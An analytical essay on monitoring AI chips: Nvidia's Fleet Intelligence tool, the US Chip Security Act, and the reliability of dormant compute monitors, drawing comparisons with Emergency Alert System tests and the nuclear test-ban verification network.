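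On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

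Nvidia did not say how it would enforce the requirement or penalise companies that fail to comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found no timetable either. Until Nvidia gives these details, the requirement is only an announced policy, and it is too early to judge how many companies will comply.

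The company also said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It doesn't appear to have given a total, such as the number of GPUs that non-US neoclouds own. Nvidia's own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so the covered number is probably a small share of those in use. It is also not much larger than the number involved in one smuggling case. At an assumed price of $40,000 for a GPU and its share of the server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought 62,500 GPUs.

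Making the tool compulsory changes what Nvidia can infer from a missing chip. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a provider bought 10,000 GPUs, and 9,400 report from the right country. If the tool is optional, the provider may not have installed the agent on the other 600, but if it is compulsory, Nvidia can ask where they are. Some GPUs are always offline, though, because they are in storage or awaiting repair. If 5% are normally offline, an honest provider would have about 500 missing, only slightly fewer than the 600 missing from a provider that had also diverted 100.

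A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it, and Fleet Intelligence would correctly report the chip as being in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November with new rules on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia also reportedly wants non-Chinese customers to account for at least 51% of each cloud provider's sales. A location check can't verify that share, and enforcing it would require monitoring the customers.

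Some customers seem willing to accept the tool in return for chips. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that the new US rules were time-consuming and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". One seller's opinion is weak evidence, though it fits the earlier observation that buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives.

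### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would put a similar duty into law and extend it well beyond neoclouds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to a statement by Foster in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it allowed "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The requirement would apply only as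 far as practicable, using techniques feasible at the time.

The Act would not necessarily make Fleet Intelligence or a similar tool compulsory, because the Commerce Department would choose how to verify a chip's location. It could accept inspections of data centres or formal declarations by companies, neither of which needs new technology, or it could require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. The signal is the hardest method to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that it was also the cheapest, according to Infobae.

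The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information that a restricted buyer may have obtained their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Commerce Department would then study further safeguards. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft that excluded consumer hardware, prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A study of this kind limits what is required at first, but it also puts further requirements on the official agenda.

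Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the Act is too weak. The text describes inspections as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this concern, because prosecutors allege that the smugglers used falsified paperwork and dummy servers, and shipped the real hardware onward after inspections. Rehman also objects that the one-year deadline is longer than the one in the original bill.

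The industry's best-known objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that trade groups also argue mandatory tracking would discourage exports and shift sales to Chinese competitors. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the bill could impose new compliance costs on Nvidia.

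Supporters reply that Nvidia had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the Act, also says the trade groups' position is circular, because they want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect but oppose the law that would lead to such a deployment. The center adds that the bill is flexible, since its staff read the option of on-site audits as protecting data centres with no outside connection.

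Foster went further in November, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, so the only source is a politician who wants the bill to pass. The announcement of 30 November is stronger evidence, because a company that plans to use location checks for government audits can hardly claim that they are impossible.

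Locating chips seems feasible when customers cooperate, since Nvidia has evidently built software that reports where their chips are. Neither Foster's account nor the announcement shows whether the software can also do the harder job of locating a chip whose owner is trying to deceive it. The objection about lost sales doesn't depend on the technology. Beijing's reaction in 2025 gives that objection some support, since buyers elsewhere might also come to see American chips as a security risk, but nobody seems to have estimated how many would switch.

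By early December, the Act's chances depended on the annual defence bill, which supporters of Section 702 also hoped to use. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already included the Act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed and that negotiators had made only minimal changes.

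As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the bill. The White House could still lobby for changes, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline stays in the final text and the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

### From location to permission to run

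The Act would let the US government locate a chip but not turn it off. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced GPUs to have licences and each GPU to verify its licence before it could connect. This would move the law from verification to enforcement, using a form of the operating licence described earlier.

If a smuggled chip never responds to a location check, the check shows only that the chip is missing, and its new owner can keep using it. The second step would prevent this by requiring a licence for the chip to run, so a chip that didn't respond would stop working. Chips would also stop working for honest owners whose connection failed or whose licence was late.

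Blocking unlicensed chips is also harder to engineer than locating them. When Foster first proposed it in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described it as significantly more challenging. A licence check has to be built into the chip or its firmware so that the owner can't remove it, while a location check can run as ordinary software alongside the chip.

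Foster had already proposed both location tracking and control in May 2025, seven months before Nvidia presented its software. This counts against treating his new proposal as surveillance creep, in which tracking leads to control. But the proposal's chance of success may have changed. By Volokh's argument about costs, a licensing rule becomes easier to pass once exported chips have a secure way to identify themselves and report to a government. If the Commerce Department chooses inspections instead, the chips will have no such mechanism, and adding a licensing rule will cost about as much as before.

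Foster's plan also leaves open who would control the licences. If the Commerce Department alone could sign them, the US government could stop AI chips in other countries by withholding its signature. Buyers would know about this mechanism, so it would not be a secret backdoor, but Nvidia could no longer tell them that its chips had no kill switch.

### One company's decision

Nvidia made an optional tool required for one group of customers within a year of presenting it and less than seven months after its general release. This seems to strongly support the view that voluntary monitoring doesn't stay voluntary, but it is weaker evidence about the designs in earlier sections, because they would not have let one company make that decision.

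| | Fleet Intelligence | The seven-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it compulsory | Nvidia | Five of seven states |
| Agreed condition for doing so | None | Set out in a treaty |
| End date | None announced | The treaty's expiry date |
| What it reports | Identity, location, power, temperature, use and errors | Whether a training run exceeds the cap |
| Can it stop a chip? | No | Only if the states choose enforcement |

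Owners could refuse the software only as long as Nvidia let them. Such an option is one of the weakest ways to keep a monitor inactive, along with a promise not to use a working system. The software was optional only briefly, which fits the premise that a monitor spreads when its holder can act alone and has a reason to. We can't tell from this case whether a rule requiring several signatures would have slowed the change, because there was no such rule.

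It is also uncertain whether having the tool led to the requirement. Congress was considering mandatory tracking before the tool was public, and Nvidia may have built it partly because it expected to need it. But Nvidia could announce the requirement the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress that week only because the software already existed. Without it, the company could only have promised to develop something.

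That speed supports the lead-time argument for building early. It also worries people who fear misuse, because the same preparation would have let Nvidia impose a less justified requirement just as quickly. Nvidia didn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it required the tool. If it had needed signatures from, say, the United States, Malaysia and Singapore, the two Asian governments could have asked for an expiry date, or for the agent to report only which country each chip was in.

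## What inactivity costs in reliability

Fleet Intelligence sends readings continuously, so an operator will soon notice if it stops. A dormant monitor reports nothing even when it works, so nobody notices if it breaks. Engineers call this a latent fault, a defect in an unused system that stays hidden until somebody tests or needs the system. A monitor's clock battery might run down, or its memory might lose the signing key, while the AI chip beside it keeps training models.

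### How many monitors would be silent

Emergency generators and sprinklers have the same problem, and safety engineers use a simple formula to estimate it. Suppose a device develops faults at a constant rate of λ a year, and technicians test it every τ years and repair whatever they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device is faulty is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so on average it is half of that:

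average unavailability ≈ λτ / 2

Unavailability is the share of time during which the device would fail if needed. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) derives a more general formula for systems with several components, and limits such approximations to cases where λτ is far below 0.01. For a single device, the simple approximation is accurate to within 1% when λτ is 0.02.

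Suppose the monitors in the running example develop faults at a rate of 2% a year. No one has measured the real rate by leaving such monitors idle for years and counting the failures. If technicians test and repair all 100,000 monitors every year, the average unavailability is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%, so about 1,000 monitors are faulty on an average day. If nobody tests them for five years and the states then activate them, the share of faulty monitors is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so about 9,500 monitors produce no signal.

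Until activation, the states would have no sign that a monitor had failed. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of the systems that protect nuclear power stations, calculates both real unavailability, counted from when a fault occurs, and visible unavailability, counted from when someone detects it. For monitors that nobody has tested in five years, the real unavailability is 9.5% and the visible unavailability is zero.

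After activation, inspectors can't immediately tell whether a silent monitor is faulty or its owner disabled it to hide a forbidden run. If they could examine 50 devices a day, 9,500 silent monitors would take 190 days. The chips beside those monitors would still work, and together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 122 days, so someone who controlled them all could finish a forbidden run before the inspectors finished. With 1,000 silent monitors, the examination would take 20 days and the run more than three years.

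Inspectors could find out sooner whether anyone had cheated by examining a random sample of silent devices. If an owner had disabled 1,000 monitors on top of the 9,500 faulty ones, a sample of 30 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would have to know where the silent devices were, the tampering would have to leave traces, and the inspectors would have to recognise false traces. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is for tamper detection to rarely raise false alarms. If an enclosure wiped its keys because of a knock or a power fault, the monitor would go silent and an honest owner would look guilty.

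### What the formula leaves out

*Politiques de Tests Partiels & Systèmes de Sécurité* (2010) lists the assumptions behind calculations of this kind: faults occur independently, a full test finds all of them, and technicians repair them immediately, which makes the system as good as new. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI monitors.

A test may miss faults in parts it doesn't use. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates the faults that periodic tests can find from those that only a real demand reveals. Suppose a yearly test of the monitors can find 90% of the faults that occur. For example, it might check that a monitor counts correctly but not that a foreign inspectorate can read the report. In the fifth year, an average of about 900 monitors would have a fault that the next test will find, and another 900 would have one that no test will find. By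 the tenth year, the number with faults that no test will find would have grown to about 1,900, while the number with faults that the next test will find would still be about 900.

The assumption of independence is probably the worst of the three. The monitors all run the same software, so one bad update or expired certificate could stop all of them. If a tenth of the 2% fault rate comes from shared faults, the expected number of faulty monitors after five years without a test is still about 9,500, but there is a 99% chance of about 8,600 and a 1% chance of all 100,000. States that planned for 9,500 faulty monitors would be unprepared to lose every one.

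A fault that every monitor shares is easier to find, though, because a test of one monitor can reveal it. To find individual faults, technicians have to test every monitor. It would therefore make sense to test a few monitors often and all of them occasionally.

### The 2011 test of the Emergency Alert System

The US Emergency Alert System lets the president speak to the country through radio and television stations in an emergency. According to *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013), a report by the FCC, the US communications regulator, no president had ever used this function. Nobody had tested it nationwide until 9 November 2011, although the system's predecessor dated from 1963.

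The rest of the system was in regular use. Stations took part in weekly and monthly tests and relayed thousands of local warnings a year. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, regularly tested its connection to the first stations in the chain. But local warnings use recorded messages, while a presidential alert opens a live audio channel, so none of this tested the whole path such an alert would take.

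To send a national alert, FEMA telephones a special code to a group of entry stations (63 in 2011). Other stations pick up the alert from these and rebroadcast it to still more stations. In the 2011 national test, 82% of the roughly 16,700 broadcasters and cable facilities in the FCC's count received the alert.

This figure covers only the broadcasters and cable operators that reported. *Emergency Alerting* (2013), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that more than a year after the test, 61% of them had filed the required report. The others might have missed the alert or just skipped the paperwork, so the true reception rate was between about 50%, if they all missed it, and 89%, if they all received it. Of those that reported, only 61% had managed to pass the alert on to other stations.

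Reception ranged from about 6% in Oregon to 100% in Delaware. Independent faults would have produced much more even results. Oregon had no entry station, so its broadcasters relied on a public radio station in Portland. That station's equipment rejected the alert partway through because the alert carried the location code for Washington, D.C. Three of the 63 entry stations failed, and wholly or largely because of this, nearly 90% of broadcasters in New Mexico, almost 70% in Alabama and all of those in American Samoa missed the alert.

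A fault at one entry station had much wider effects. Its equipment played the message back to FEMA, which transmitted the echo over the original. Stations across the country received garbled audio or a second set of alert tones, which caused some equipment to cut the alert off. Some stations also broadcast the alert three minutes late because it was time-stamped 2:03 instead of 2:00 and their equipment waited until then.

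The FCC concluded that the system was "basically sound", and most reporting stations received the first national alert, which is fairly impressive. But a monitoring agreement needs better coverage than a warning system, because people who miss a warning may hear it from a neighbour. If 18% of the monitors in the running example failed, the 18,000 chips beside them could reach the cap in about two months.

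Later tests went better. *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*, from TV Technology, counts seven national tests up to October 2023. *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024) gives a reception rate of 96.6% for the October 2023 test, up from 89.3% in 2021. Repeated testing probably helped, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the 2023 alert started on an internet-based system and the 2021 alert used only broadcasts. Outdated software was still a problem in the 2023 test.

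### No record from before activation

Repairing a monitor doesn't recover data that it never collected. In the running example, sales records might show that owners bought 100,000 chips, but only 90,500 respond after activation. Over five years, owners will also have scrapped, resold and lost some chips. A chip that disappeared last week is much more suspicious than one that disappeared four years ago, but inspectors can't use the monitors to tell the two apart if the monitors have never reported before.

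The missing record of earlier work is harder to replace. A company that used 50,000 chips for the three weeks before activation could have put about 9 × 10^25 operations into a model. If the states count this work as zero, the company can add almost another 10^26 operations and finish with a model trained on nearly twice the cap, even though every monitor works correctly and records no violation.

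The states could instead count every operation the company's chips could have performed. But 50,000 chips can perform 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, sixteen times the cap. By this standard, any large company that had owned its chips for a few months would count as violating the cap, even if it had only used them to answer customers' queries.

Billing records, electricity bills and the developer's own logs could narrow the range, but the developer controls most of these and might not have kept them in a form inspectors could check. Inspectors would also lack a record of normal activity at each data centre. If traffic between a developer's chips fell by a third in the week after activation, inspectors couldn't tell from the monitors whether the developer had stopped a forbidden run, moved one elsewhere or finished an ordinary project.

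### The weeks after the decision

Even if every monitor works, activation takes time. The keyholders have to meet and sign, which took three weeks in the first version of the example. Owners then have to install the signed file, and a data centre operator won't restart all its machines at once while customers are using them.

Suppose half of the remaining working monitors become active each week. After seven weeks, more than 99% of the 90,500 are active. During those weeks, the chips still waiting could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, and the chips with faulty monitors another 4 × 10^25. The total is more than the cap, although many companies would share the chips, so no single company could use all of them for one run.

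Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs to be suitable for installation at short notice, in case countries have not managed to cooperate years before a treaty. Monitors already in place save the time needed to build and fit them, but it still takes time to agree, install the file and repair whatever is broken.

The delay also warns companies, because the activation process is public. A company with 50,000 chips needs about 23 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If it starts on the day the states begin collecting signatures, and they take three weeks, it can gain the two more days it needs by installing the file late.

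A violator with more time could copy a half-trained model to chips without monitors, or damage its own monitors and blame old faults. That excuse is much more plausible if 9,500 monitors are already faulty. The states could activate the monitors in secret to avoid giving any warning, but then owners would in effect have bought chips with a backdoor.

Advance warning of activation can sometimes help. A company that sees activation coming may cancel a risky run instead of hiding it, and honest owners can use the time to prepare their machines. The states could also require companies to preserve their logs from the day the activation process begins, as courts do with parties to a lawsuit. A determined cheat could still delete the logs, but doing so would be a violation.

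### Sensors that run and inspectors who wait

Part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is operating, and another part is waiting for the treaty to take effect, which requires ratification by 44 named states. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), nine of them still have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia.

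The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, has built a worldwide network of sensors. They detect vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating. *Putting the CTBT into practice* calls running the sensors without the treaty in force "provisional operation".

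Provisional operation avoids many of the problems of inactivity. If a station fails, its data stop arriving and somebody can repair it. Analysts have years of records for comparison, and nobody has to activate anything when a suspicious explosion occurs. Floyd, in *Less testing was a choice*, says that the network detected every declared North Korean test. He heads the CTBTO and has an interest in its success, but the tests were real events that the network had to detect without a rehearsal.

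The network has also survived a political setback. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, but Floyd told Chernenko, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. Russia may be continuing because member states get access to the data from all the stations.

On-site inspections, in which experts search an area for evidence of an explosion, can't take place until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. For now, the CTBTO can only practise. It has held three full exercises in 30 years, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) shows that the organisation had planned the third for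 2025.

These exercises find weaknesses. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* says reviews of the 2008 exercise identified many elements that still needed work. Planners of the 2014 exercise set out to test 15 of the 17 techniques listed in the treaty, considerably more than in 2008. In Namibia, about 250 experts took part, some playing the inspectors and others the state under inspection. The organisers had hidden physical evidence for the inspectors to find.

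An exercise can test how quickly inspectors could be sent, and the CTBTO has held a separate one for the days between a formal request and the inspectors' departure. The treaty gives the council four days to decide and the inspectors six days from the request to arrive. They would look for gases including xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so more than half would be gone by the time they arrived. An exercise can't show whether 30 governments would vote to send inspectors, or how a state that had really tested a weapon would treat them.

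The lack of inspections already matters, because no state can request one even when it might settle a dispute over suspected tests. AP reports that the US State Department has voiced concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and that President Trump accused both countries of conducting tests in late 2025. According to Floyd, the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, so it might miss a much smaller test.

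The comparison with AI has limits. A seismic station can detect an explosion from far outside a secret test site and reveals little about the country that hosts it, whereas a monitor that counts operations sits inside a company's machines. The closest AI equivalents to the sensors are probably outside measurements, such as a data centre's power use, which reveal less about the work but are easier to falsify. The sensors are now also used for purposes such as tsunami warnings and research on whale migration. Few people would object to these uses, but AI companies might object if a network meant to check a training cap acquired new uses so easily.

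### Drills and other partial remedies

The simplest remedy is a scheduled drill, in which the states switch the monitors on for an hour and check that each one responds. With yearly drills, about 1,000 monitors would be faulty on an average day. Michigan Public's *A nationwide Emergency Alert System test takes place today* (2026) notes that US law requires a national test of the alert system at least every three years. At that interval, about 2,900 monitors would be faulty, compared with about 80 if the drills were monthly.

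A yearly drill would also show which chips were present, giving inspectors a baseline for the chips, though not for the work they run. But owners who know the date could bring diverted chips back for the drill, so a random date would be better. If drills need the usual five signatures, the keyholders would get practice too.

People planning a drill have to decide how closely it should resemble a real activation. The 2011 alert test used the live code because, under the rules at the time, equipment would have treated the test code differently. But some cable operators couldn't show a slide saying it was only a test, and the agencies worried that people who couldn't hear the message would think the emergency was real, so the agencies cut the test from three minutes to 30 seconds. The shorter test caused a new failure because one participant's equipment couldn't relay an alert shorter than 75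 seconds.

The nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System (EAS) on 17 November 2026 used the test code, according to Legal 500's *Reminder* (2026). Langan's *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (2026) describes early reports as good, but stations have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed results. CNN's *This is only a test* reports that officials scheduled the test after the midterm elections to avoid alarming voters, and that it still fed conspiracy theories on social media. States that briefly switched on monitors in rival countries should expect a worse reaction.

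A drill can also turn into a false activation. In January 2018, an official in Hawaii sent a live missile alert to phones across the state during a drill, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. If each drill of the AI monitors had a 0.1% chance of activating them by mistake, the risk of at least one false activation over five years would be about 0.5% with yearly drills and about 5.8% with monthly drills. Monthly drills would keep about 900 more monitors working than yearly drills, but that may not be worth the added risk if the monitors can halt a data centre.

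A dummy workload is a calculation that inspectors write themselves, so they know what the monitor should report. A program of 10^17 operations would occupy each chip for about 100 seconds, and the counter should show 10^17 at the end. This tests whether the monitor responds and whether it is accurate, without revealing anything about the owner's work. The calculation should run across many chips, because a test on one chip can't find errors in how the monitors combine their counts.

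An owner who can recognise the dummy workload can make the monitor work properly only while that workload is running. Volkswagen did the same with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The dummy workload should therefore look like real training and arrive without notice, but this means the monitor has to be on when the owner's own work may also be running.

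In a voluntary pilot, some owners run the monitors permanently on part of their fleet. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips took part and received the same updates as the rest, the pilot could reveal a bad update within days and show how well the monitors handle real work. It wouldn't find faults specific to individual chips among the other 98,000, and companies that volunteer are probably not the ones most likely to cheat. Officials tried the live national alert in Alaska in 2010 and 2011 and used the results to plan the national test, but a trial in Alaska could hardly have exposed the missing entry station in Oregon.

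The fourth remedy is to keep one narrow function running all the time, as the CTBTO does with its sensors. Each monitor could send a signed message once a day to confirm only that it works. With faults at 2% a year, an average of only about three monitors would be faulty without anyone knowing, provided that sending the message tested the parts that fail. Inspectors would also know within a day if a chip went missing. But the messages would reveal how many chips each owner had running, and the states would find it easier to ask for one more line of data in an existing message than to introduce reporting.

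| Remedy | What it finds | What it misses | How far it gives up dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly drill | Most faults, and missing chips once a year | Faults in parts the drill doesn't use | Every monitor is on for an hour a year |
| Dummy workload | Inaccurate counts | Cheating by owners who recognise it | Monitors are on for minutes, and count only the inspectors' work if the owner's is paused |
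| Voluntary pilot | Shared faults, and problems with real work | Individual faults on all other chips | Completely for the volunteers, not at all for others |
| Daily signal | Dead monitors and missing chips within a day | Faults in the unused counting functions | Completely for one function |

A monitor could also test itself and show the result only to its owner. Nothing would leave the data centre, so the monitor would still be dormant from the states' point of view. Honest owners could then replace faulty monitors before activation. Fewer monitors would then fail to respond when activated, making it harder for a cheat to pass off a disabled monitor as a faulty one. This depends on owners paying to repair a device that many of them would rather not have, so the agreement would have to require repairs and check them with occasional drills.

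These remedies provide no record of work done before activation, except for work in a pilot. The sealed log described earlier would provide one, but the states would have to keep the monitors' most sensitive measurement running rather than dormant.
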